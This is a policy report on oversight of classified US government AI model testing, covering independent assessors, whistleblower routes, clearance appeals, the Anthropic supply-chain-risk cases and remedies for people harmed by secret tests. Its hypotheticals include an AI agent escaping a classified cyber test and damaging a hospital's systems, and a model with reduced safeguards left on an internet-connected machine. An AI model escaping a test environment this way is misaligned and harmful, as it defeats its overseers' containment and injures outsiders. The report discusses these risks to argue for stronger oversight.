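These arrangements apply to companies. For the government's own classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409, the Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres are research organisations that work for a government sponsor over the long term but aren't government offices. The federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

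The proposal responds to the federation's complaint that the Director of the NSA both sets and applies the standard for a covered frontier model. The think tank IAPS reads the order as requiring wider consultation on the threshold, but even under that reading, nobody outside the executive branch takes part.

Under the proposal, the centres would assess the developers' models, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service's security before officials decide whether to authorise it. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their sponsoring agreements also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

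Such an assessor could find faults in a test that change its result. Suppose a model counts as covered if it solves at least 60% of 200 classified hacking tasks. A new model solves 105 of them, or 52.5%, so the agency tells the developer that the model isn't covered. The assessor then discovers that 30 of the tasks are broken and impossible to solve. The model therefore solved 105 of the 170 working tasks, or about 62%, and should have been covered.

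This is technical validation. The assessor has corrected an important mistake, but could do so without asking whether the model had internet access during the test or who will learn about the software flaws it found. To turn the proposal into ethics review, the Defense Department would have to send the centre each plan before the test began and ask it to consider the effects on outsiders, volunteers and staff. The centre would need people who understand research ethics and incident response as well as benchmarks. It would also need the power to refuse a plan or attach conditions, or at least to make a named official answer its objections in writing before the test. The federation's proposal would leave the final decision about the model to the agencies and does not give a centre any say over whether a test runs.

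The federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts. The contracts would let work start sooner, but somebody would still have to pay for the analysts' time. Delay is a more serious problem. According to Charnock and colleagues, the longest outside evaluations take more than 20 working days, or at least 28 calendar days. The government has only 30 days with a covered model, so an assessor would have two days at most. The centre would therefore have to check the benchmark and the test plan before the model arrived.

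The hardest objection to answer is that the centres depend on the government. The federation counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, and those relationships do help get the work done. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays them. A centre that refused an NSA test would be obstructing part of its own sponsor. The limits on outside work that keep a centre from relying on developers' money also make it harder to replace the sponsor's money.

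The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes giving the Commerce Department a new federally funded centre that could recruit from the same pool as industry. Because Commerce would sponsor it, the centre could review the NSA's plans without risking its main contract. It would be a poor choice to review CAISI's tests, because CAISI is part of Commerce. Commerce and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would do better to have their centres review each other's tests.

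## Where can someone with a clearance take a complaint?

If no reviewer stops an unsafe secret test, someone working on it may still try to. A cleared worker at a US intelligence agency can lawfully take classified concerns to a superior, the intelligence committees of Congress or an inspector general, an official inside an agency who investigates complaints about it. But the formal route to Congress can take four weeks, which is longer than many AI tests last. AI company staff and outside evaluators mostly rely on newer laws, which are narrow or still unfinished.

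Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency is running the invented biology study, and an engineer at one of its contractors maintains the computers. The plan is to run the model, with its safeguards reduced, on an isolated machine. She finds that the machine can reach the internet and also holds the marking rubric. The project manager tells her to carry on because the developer wants the results by Friday.

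### Whom the engineer may tell

An employee with a clearance can take a complaint to someone above her manager. Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which President Obama signed in 2012, protects disclosures to supervisors in the employee's chain of command, up to the head of the agency. It also protects disclosures to the agency's inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, and the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, whose remit covers all 18 US intelligence agencies and offices. A 2014 statute extended protection to disclosures made to the House and Senate intelligence committees and their members, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for Congress.

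She can try these people in any order. It makes sense to start with an agency official, who could have the machine disconnected within the hour. Obama's list refers to supervisors in an agency, but her own boss works for a private company, so she may find it harder to claim protection later if she tells only her boss.

She may not give classified facts to a journalist, a foreign government, the volunteers, her husband or her own senator, unless the senator sits on the intelligence committee. If the model attacked a hospital's network, she couldn't use classified details to warn the hospital herself.

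### The 1998 Act and its deadlines

The engineer would use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 to bring a formal complaint to Congress. The Act originally set out a procedure for complaints but gave no specific protection from reprisal. It covers contractors as well as employees, and the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) lists the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA among the agencies whose contractors may use it.

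If she complains to her agency's inspector general on 1 June, the deadlines are roughly these:

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 June | The agency's inspector general passes the complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general |
| 22 June | The department's inspector general decides whether it is credible and, if so, sends it to the head of the agency |
| 29 June | The head of the agency sends it to the intelligence committees, with any comments |

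The dates apply if the 14 days for deciding whether the complaint is credible start when the department's inspector general receives it. If they start when the complainant first makes the complaint, the process takes three weeks. An agency head with a conflict of interest must return the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it through the Defense Secretary instead. The inspector general has three days to tell her about each action.

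The procedure DeVine describes doesn't require the agency to pause the test in the meantime. By 29 June the volunteers would have gone home, and anything that had escaped through the internet connection would have been loose for weeks. The Act does let her immediately tell a member or staff member of an intelligence committee that she has complained, and when. She can't reveal the substance of the complaint that way, but knowing it exists might prompt the committee to call the agency.

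### Is a badly designed test an "urgent concern"?

The Act applies only to an "urgent concern", and its definition has three parts:

| What the definition covers | A possible example from the study |
|---|---|
| A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that is a matter of national security | The model with reduced safeguards can reach the internet |
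| A false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, or deliberately withholding an important fact from it | The agency has told a committee that it keeps all such models offline |
| Reprisal, or a threat of it, for reporting an urgent concern | The manager threatens to have the engineer removed |

The engineer's complaint fits the first part fairly well. A complaint that 40 volunteers per group are too few would probably fail, because a weak experiment isn't usually a flagrant problem. It would have a better chance if officials planned to declare a dangerous model safe based on the result. The definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so she couldn't use the Act to argue that governments should never run this kind of study.

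Congress has since widened the definition of an "urgent concern". The concern no longer has to involve classified information, and a complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community no longer has to be about something under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence. The Inspector General's *Disclosure of Urgent Concern Form* (2019) gives the older, narrower definition, so it could mislead someone filing a complaint.

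Recent decisions suggest that inspectors general apply the definition strictly. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) summarises complaints from October 2025 to March 2026. In one complaint, a former intelligence employee had allegedly told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans. The inspector general rejected the complaint partly because no collection had occurred and the instruction might only have been a discussion. An inspector general could use the same reasoning to reject a complaint about a test that has not started, which is when an objection is most useful. A signed test plan would be stronger evidence than a remembered conversation, and the engineer can also point to a connection that already exists.

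The inspector general rejected another complaint because the person who filed it had no direct knowledge of officials' intentions and mostly speculated about their motives. More evidence arrived after the 14 days ended, and the office said it might look into the matter under its other powers. The engineer would do well to include the network logs in her first complaint and leave out her theory about why the manager ignored her.

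She also needs standing, which means the Act must cover her. The inspector general turned away one person who accused a defence contractor of misusing Top Secret information, because that person's employer did not qualify as part of the intelligence community or one of its contractors. The office passed the allegation to the Defense Department's inspector general and two law-enforcement agencies. Standing could easily be a problem in AI testing. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but CISA and the Commerce Department's testing centre are not, so two engineers who report the same fault in the same kind of test could have different rights.

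### If the inspector general says no

If the inspector general doesn't find the engineer's complaint credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, she can take it to the intelligence committees herself. She must first notify the head of the agency, through the inspector general, and then follow the head's instructions on protecting classified material. The agency therefore learns of her plan before the committees hear from her.

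If the inspector general decides that her complaint isn't an urgent concern, her options are less clear. DeVine reads the Act as still letting her inform the committees, and notes that Congress declared its own "need to know" about wrongdoing in the executive branch. But a flow chart in the *Semiannual Report* shows the Act's process ending with that decision. She should ask the committees' staff how to proceed before she tells them anything classified.

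Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide which complaints are urgent because of a dispute in 2019. An intelligence employee filed a complaint about President Trump, and the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence. The Justice Department advised the director that the complaint was not an urgent concern, partly because the President is not a member of the intelligence community. The director did not forward it to Congress, but the inspector general told Congress about the disagreement, and the complaint eventually led to Trump's first impeachment. Now that inspectors general have sole authority, an agency's lawyers can't block a complaint in the same way, but the engineer has nobody to appeal to if the inspector general is wrong, since the courts can't review the decision.

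The Director of National Intelligence can stop an investigation by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community if that is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The director has to explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

### Reprisal through a clearance

Her employer could dismiss her, or an official who wanted to get rid of her could have her clearance suspended. Without it, she could not enter the facility, and the company could truthfully say it had no work for her.

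PPD-19 was the first measure to give intelligence staff specific protection from reprisal. It forbids officials to punish a lawful disclosure by changing someone's job or pay, ordering a psychiatric examination or taking away a clearance. Congress put these protections into statute in 2014 but did not add specific protection for contractors until January 2018. Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked classified documents in 2013, had claimed that official channels did not protect someone in his position. His claim had some merit with regard to reprisal, although the 1998 Act did let contractors complain.

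In the six months to March 2026, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community was still handling requests under the directive, PPD-19, as well as under the later statutes. A President acting alone could cancel the directive, but only Congress could repeal the statutes.

If the engineer lost her clearance, she would first use her agency's review process, in which the inspector general determines whether the decision was a reprisal. The agency wins if it can show it would more likely than not have made the same decision without her complaint. Clearance officials consider debts, foreign contacts and personal conduct, so an agency can often find another reason. The 2014 statute lets government employees keep their employment status during a clearance appeal, but DeVine notes that this part of the law does not describe protections for contractors.

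She could then ask for an external review panel of three inspectors general, chaired by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. Contractors can request one too, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures*. The chair decides whether to convene the panel, which then has 180 days to finish its review. Even if the panel decides in her favour, the agency only has to consider its recommendation. The 2014 statute gives her no right to take the clearance decision to court.

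Anonymity would protect her better than any of this, but it would be hard to keep. Without her consent, an inspector general may reveal her name only when an investigation makes that unavoidable, or to a Justice Department official deciding whether to prosecute. The rule doesn't bind anyone else who learns her name. In a study with strict need-to-know lists, perhaps four people can see the network settings, so the manager could probably guess who complained.

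### How complaints turn out

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026. None reached the intelligence committees. The inspector general judged three neither urgent nor credible and found that two complainants had no standing. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open.

In the same six months, the office finished six investigations into alleged reprisals. It upheld none in full and one in part. That complaint came from an employee who said they had missed out on pay and two promotions after making a disclosure. In the case closest to the engineer's, a contractor claimed that two officials had cut off the contractor's computer access and recommended ending the contract, but investigators did not substantiate the claim. Judging by the case numbers, four of the six cases dated from 2023, so those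 complainants probably waited about two years or longer for an answer.

External review is also slow. The office received five new requests for a panel, closed three and still had 28 under evaluation. At that rate it would need more than four years to clear them. The 180-day limit doesn't cover this wait, because it starts only once a panel exists. In February 2026 the office moved the work to its lawyers, partly to speed it up.

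These numbers are too small to show whether the system treats people fairly. Most of the complaints may have been weak (one was a personal employment grievance), or reprisal may be common but hard to prove when the agency holds the evidence. The figures also leave out most cases handled by individual agencies' inspectors general. A 2019 law requires a system for notifying the central office of such complaints, but only a few of the agencies' offices take part, and their reports arrive too late to be much use.

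More worryingly, the office says it usually has to ask the agency for information, even though the law gives it direct access to everything it needs, however highly classified. The people who retrieve the files may work closely with the subject of the investigation or even report to them. The office says this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction", and it had substantial delays in the latest period. In the engineer's case, the manager who ignored her might also control the network logs.

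### The 2025 dismissals

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Defense Department's, whose office would handle the engineer's complaint. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate anyone.

The dismissals do not seem to have stopped people from complaining to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The office opened 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026, up from 169 in the same period a year earlier. But 111 came from staff of the Director of National Intelligence, whose office was reorganising, and 101 from the general public. Only 17 came from the NSA and one from the Energy Department.

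A count of incoming complaints also can't show whether inspectors general have become more cautious. An inspector general who has seen colleagues lose their jobs might hesitate to call a President's favourite programme a flagrant problem, and nobody outside the office could distinguish that hesitation from an honest judgement that the complaint was weak.

### The case for closed channels, and against

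The government restricts these complaints mainly because a secret given to a reporter also reaches every hostile intelligence service. An inspector general can hear the whole story and check it against the files, which a journalist usually can't do. DeVine adds that staff who trust the official process are more likely to use it and less likely to leak. These arguments are strong for the marking rubric, because publishing the rubric could do more harm than the faulty test.

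POGO, which campaigns for government accountability, objects that national-security whistleblowers face a more complicated process than others and must alert their agency before they approach Congress. It also argues that agencies can abuse clearance reviews to end a critic's career, and that no independent body enforces the legal protections. The figures from the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community are consistent with this criticism but don't prove it.

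The two sides are arguing about different parts of the problem. Secrecy is a good reason to control who hears a complaint, but it doesn't justify letting an agency head disregard a panel of three inspectors general, or letting a test continue while they investigate. Congress could change both without disclosing classified information to the public.

The intelligence committees may become more active in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have promised wide-ranging oversight of AI companies. But in November Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks for information about their government work, and to work with it on the response, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If a committee followed up the engineer's complaint by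 asking her company for records, the company would have to notify the White House. It is unclear whether the directive affects individual whistleblowers.

### A federal scientist outside the intelligence agencies

A scientist at the Commerce Department's testing centre would complain under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal civil servants outside the intelligence agencies. The Act protects reports of lawbreaking and of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, so a report about a reckless test could be protected even if the test broke no rule.

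The scientist can even give the facts to a newspaper if they are unclassified and no other law forbids their release. The scientist can take classified facts to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal staff. The scientist can also take them to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community classified them and they reveal no intelligence sources or methods. The statutory protection against losing a clearance in reprisal applies across the executive branch, so it covers the scientist too.

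Unlike the engineer, the scientist can also take a reprisal claim to a neutral judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board and then to the board itself. But in February 2025 Trump fired Cathy Harris, the board's only Democrat. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* argues that politicisation of the Office of Special Counsel has also made staff fear that it will handle their complaints unfairly.

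Officials have applied a harder standard of proof to employees whose job includes finding faults, as a tester's job may. These employees have to show actual retaliation, while other federal whistleblowers need to show only that their disclosure contributed to what happened to them. Senator Chuck Grassley has introduced a bill to apply the easier standard to everyone, according to Capitol Releases.

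### AI company staff and outside evaluators

Suppose a developer supplied the model for the biology study, and one of its employees in California, who has no clearance, hears about the internet connection from a colleague. The information may still be classified even though the colleague mentioned it. The employee can report it to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who may receive complaints from anyone. If the developer is itself a contractor to an intelligence agency, the employee may also be able to use the 1998 Act. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees* summarises the current law as treating a proper disclosure to an inspector general as authorised even if the person making it has no clearance.

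California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some AI company staff who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act on it. It covers only employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law separately protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53.

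A leaked weapons rubric might meet that threshold, but the attack on Hugging Face almost certainly would not. Sayidali and colleagues argue that protection under federal law would also have been uncertain for an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that attack and warned the government, because laws for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. State law cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets.

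An outside evaluator who has signed only a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit rather than prison, but that can still be enough to silence people. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A developer can't fire an evaluator who works for a separate non-profit, but it can retaliate by ending the non-profit's access to its models. Employment law does little to prevent this.

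Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would be the first federal law of its kind. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the person's boss among the permitted recipients. Someone who suffered a reprisal could win back their job and receive twice their lost pay.

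Accounts differ on whether the bill covers contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as covering independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues instead attribute that coverage to a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026. Either version could still leave out an evaluator employed by a separate organisation.

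Grassley tried in late September to get the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, but it had not passed by early November. The defence bill that might carry the amendment was also unsettled in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither passes before this Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to start again. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House package would, according to its co-author's office, replace California's frontier-safety law with federal rules. The draft package includes whistleblower protections, but staff could be worse off if Congress weakened those protections and still overrode the California law.

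The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for confidential reports in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and companies can't use a confidentiality agreement to remove the protection. An evaluator in Paris who reported that a developer had hidden a serious incident would be better protected than one in California. But the directive doesn't override rules on classified information, and the AI Act's national-security exclusion still applies.

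| Person | Main channels | Protection from reprisal | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor at an intelligence agency | Agency superiors, inspectors general, intelligence committees | PPD-19 and later statutes; the external panel can only recommend | Allowed through these channels if the contractor follows security rules |
| Scientist at the Commerce Department | Inspector general, Special Counsel, Congress; the press if the facts are unclassified | The 1989 Act, with a hearing before the Merit Systems Protection Board | Allowed to an inspector general or the Special Counsel, and in some cases to Congress |
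| AI company employee without a clearance | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | SB 53 for some safety staff; the federal bill is pending | SB 53 can't authorise disclosure |
| Evaluator under a confidentiality agreement | Federal authorities; the AI Office in the EU | Uncertain in the United States; the directive in the EU | The directive leaves secrecy rules in force |

The AI laws would only be of limited help to someone complaining about the government's own tests. SB 53 concerns dangers from a developer's activities, and the federal bill covers, among other things, an AI company's failure to respond to a danger. If an agency connected the machine to the internet, the developer's employee would have to argue that the company was also at fault, perhaps because it knew about the connection and still let the agency keep a model whose safeguards the company had reduced.

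## Who can appeal when the evidence is classified?

American judges rarely decide whether the government was right to withdraw a security clearance or to call something a threat to national security. They sometimes decide whether it followed a fair procedure, or whether it punished someone for their opinions. These limits affect a reviewer who loses a clearance, a developer that disputes how the government classed its model, and an outsider whose systems a secret test damages. The outsider probably has the worst chance of a successful appeal, because they may never learn about the test.

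### A reviewer who loses a clearance

Suppose the cleared outside member of an agency's review board votes against the biology study. Three months later, the agency tells her it intends to revoke her clearance because of her contacts with a foreign university. If she thinks the vote is the real reason, she may be able to file a reprisal complaint with an inspector general. She can also appeal the revocation.

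Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the minimum procedure when an agency denies or revokes a security clearance. The agency must explain its reasons in writing, in as much detail as national security permits. The person affected can ask for the documents behind the decision, but gets only what freedom-of-information and privacy law would allow. They can hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing and put their case to an official in person. If they lose, they can appeal to a panel appointed by the head of the agency. The panel must have at least three members, two of them from outside the security field.

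The Defense Department goes further for contractors' staff, offering them a hearing before an administrative judge, who works for the department. But the head of an agency can remove a step from the procedure by personally certifying that the step would reveal classified information, and nobody can challenge that certification.

The agency can also end a reviewer's access because her work no longer requires it, which isn't a finding against her and doesn't trigger the appeal procedure. A part-time reviewer who needs a clearance for only one task is particularly easy to remove this way. If the agency doesn't renew her term on the board, she has no decision to appeal.

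### What Egan decided, and what Webster left open

Once the agency's own procedure ends, a court will probably refuse to consider whether she deserved to keep the clearance, mainly because of the Supreme Court's decision in Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). The Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Trident submarine base, because of his criminal convictions and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal employees.

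The Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Board could check whether the Navy had really denied the clearance and whether it could have moved Egan to a job that didn't need one, but not whether the denial was right. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the decision is a prediction about a person's behaviour that outsiders are badly placed to make. He added that courts have traditionally been reluctant to interfere "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

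Egan concerned only the powers of one tribunal under one statute. Lower courts have applied its reasoning much more widely, including to employees' claims that an agency revoked their clearance because of their race.

A few months later, the Supreme Court decided Webster v. Doe, a case brought by a technician whom the CIA had dismissed after he told the agency that he was gay. The Court held that the law gave the CIA's director so much discretion that judges could not review whether the dismissal was justified. But Congress had not clearly forbidden claims that a dismissal was unconstitutional, so the technician could bring those. He lost them in 1993.

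Webster concerned a dismissal, not a clearance decision, and courts still disagree about how much it helps someone in the reviewer's position. In Lee v. Garland (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to hear constitutional claims from an FBI agent who had lost his clearance, because deciding them would have required the judges to assess the FBI's reasons for revoking it.

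### Clearances and political retaliation

President Trump's revocations in 2025 tested these limits because he announced his reasons in public. In March he ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's campaign. Judge Beryl Howell struck down the whole order in May. Trump also ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of opponents, including Clinton, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the intelligence whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

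Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali temporarily blocked the revocation. He found that the government had probably punished Zaid for representing its critics, and that it had skipped the individual review it normally gives. Egan did not prevent this ruling because the judge did not have to decide whether Zaid was trustworthy. The government appealed in both cases.

Judge Ali's ruling still allowed the government to revoke Zaid's clearance through the ordinary process for some other reason. An official who wants to remove a reviewer because of her vote is unlikely to say so on social media. A letter about foreign contacts, followed by a panel and a written decision, would look like the ordinary process. The reviewer would then need evidence of the motive, and most of it would be in files she could no longer read.

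This weakens a cleared reviewer's independence even if no agency ever retaliates, because she knows that a court is unlikely to ask whether officials had a good reason to end her access. Many candidates also need a clearance for their main job, so losing it would hurt them far more than losing a seat on the board. A retired professor with a pension could vote more freely, but would still need a clearance to keep reading classified files.

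### A developer that disputes its model's designation

On the same invented benchmark of 200 classified hacking tasks with a 60% threshold, the NSA credits a new model with 124 tasks, or 62%, and tells the developer that the model is covered. The developer suspects that the marking software is too generous. If it wrongly passed only five answers, the true score is 119, or 59.5%, and the model isn't covered. The developer can't prove this because the tasks and the marking scheme are classified.

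Section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409 provides that the order creates no enforceable right. Most executive orders include a similar clause. Counsel Stack reprints one from a different AI order, which disclaims "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or in equity". Order 14409 requires the NSA's director to consult CISA before setting the threshold, but the developer couldn't sue simply because the director failed to do so.

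The clause doesn't protect the agency from every other law. The Administrative Procedure Act lets companies challenge federal agencies' arbitrary decisions, but normally only final ones with legal consequences. The designation by itself may have no legal consequences, since the programme is voluntary. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that the framework gives the government a say in which firms get early access, so the designation does have practical effects. But a court might not count an effect that the developer could avoid by leaving the programme.

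The developer would have a much better case if officials used the designation to take binding action against it, such as excluding it from contracts or making it withdraw a model. It could then argue that the government had taken its property or damaged its business without due process.

Ralls v. CFIUS (2014) shows what that argument might achieve. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training range. CFIUS, a government committee that examines foreign investments for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have told Ralls what decision it was considering, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to reply. The court did not give Ralls the classified evidence or question the President's judgement that the project was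 a threat.

In the benchmark dispute, the unclassified evidence might include the version of the model that the NSA tested, the tools it supplied and the final score. The developer could then spot a test of the wrong version, or a tool that the public product doesn't have, but not five badly marked answers. Any cleared staff at the developer could check the marking if the NSA accepted that they had a need-to-know, but Ralls doesn't require the agency to let them.

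### Anthropic and the "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the best recent evidence of how courts treat a security decision about an AI company. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to label the company a supply chain risk and banned military contractors from doing business with it.

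Because Hegseth relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both suits on the same day in March. The judges disagreed on nearly every important issue.

Judge Rita Lin compared the government's reasons with its conduct in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of them. A few days before the label was applied, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. The department kept negotiating with the company afterwards. It had also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when similar restrictions on Claude were already in force.

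Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had imposed the penalties without first giving it a chance to respond.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude might fail to work as expected in a critical defence system. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, after deployment. Lin thought that concession seriously weakened the government's case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*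 (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did the evidence justify the label? | No | Yes |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, because the penalty came first | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
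| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Result | She set aside that label and the wider bans | The label under the 2018 Act stands |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had written the opinion in Ralls, dissented. She argued that Congress passed the 2018 Act to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

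*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. The request was still pending on 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as an active restriction in the meantime.

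In California, the government has appealed against Judge Lin's earlier temporary order. The appeals court paused that case to wait for the one in Washington, and it was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the California hearing, mentions a congressional defence bill that would forbid the government to apply the label to an American company for declining contract terms.

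A developer disputing its model's designation would start from a weaker position than Anthropic did. Anthropic could petition the D.C. Circuit because the 2018 Act gives companies that right, but the executive order includes no equivalent right. Anthropic could also read the memorandum against it and point out the contradictions, while the developer in the benchmark example doesn't know which five answers to dispute.

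Court cases can also take much longer than an AI test. Anthropic won temporary relief in California after 17 days, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide its case. The government's access to a covered model lasts at most 30 days, so a developer that won after 200 days would have released the model months earlier.

### An outsider harmed by a secret test

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a classified American cyber test and damages a hospital's appointment system. The hospital cancels two days of surgery and spends $3 million on repairs. To its managers, the incident looks like an ordinary criminal attack.

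Before people harmed by a secret test can appeal, they have to find out that a government test caused the harm. The voluntary practices that US agencies published in October encourage operators to notify the owners of compromised systems, but an agency might decide that the test's existence is classified. If an affected owner, such as a hospital, makes a freedom-of-information request, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI investigated and disclosed what it found, but an intelligence agency would have much stronger reasons not to disclose a test.

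To sue, the hospital needs standing, which means a real injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Its injury is obvious, but showing that the government caused it is harder because the evidence is probably on the government's computers. A hospital that only feared a future test would have a weaker case. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared secret surveillance lacked standing. They had to show that interception of their own communications was "certainly impending", which was almost impossible because the surveillance was secret.

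The government is also immune from lawsuits unless Congress has agreed to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows claims for employees' negligence, with several exceptions. It excludes injuries suffered abroad, so a hospital in Toronto couldn't use it even if all the carelessness had happened in Maryland. Claimants must normally file with the agency within two years, though judges can extend this in exceptional circumstances. The Act also excludes "discretionary" decisions, which officials make by weighing questions of policy. Deciding whether a test needs open internet access is arguably one of these.

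Nearly 1,200 people who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests ran into this last exception when they sued over cancers they blamed on fallout. A trial judge ruled for several of them in 1984, but an appeals court reversed the decision three years later because the planning of the tests and the warnings to the public were discretionary. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990.

The exception doesn't protect an official who breaks a specific, binding rule, as the Supreme Court explained in Berkovitz v. United States (1988). The October practices are voluntary, so the hospital's claim would probably not be helped by showing that the agency ignored them. The hospital would have a much better claim if a binding rule forbade the agency to connect such a test to the internet without a reviewer's approval and the agency did it anyway. Mandatory advance review could therefore prevent some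 accidents and help the victims of others.

The last obstacle is the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in United States v. Reynolds (1953). In 1948 a military aircraft crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians killed aboard sued for negligence. They asked for the accident report, and the Air Force refused.

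The Court held that the head of the department must claim the privilege formally, after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. How closely the judge looks depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence, but once the judge accepts that secrets are at stake, the privilege applies however great that need is. The justices upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the report, and the widows then settled.

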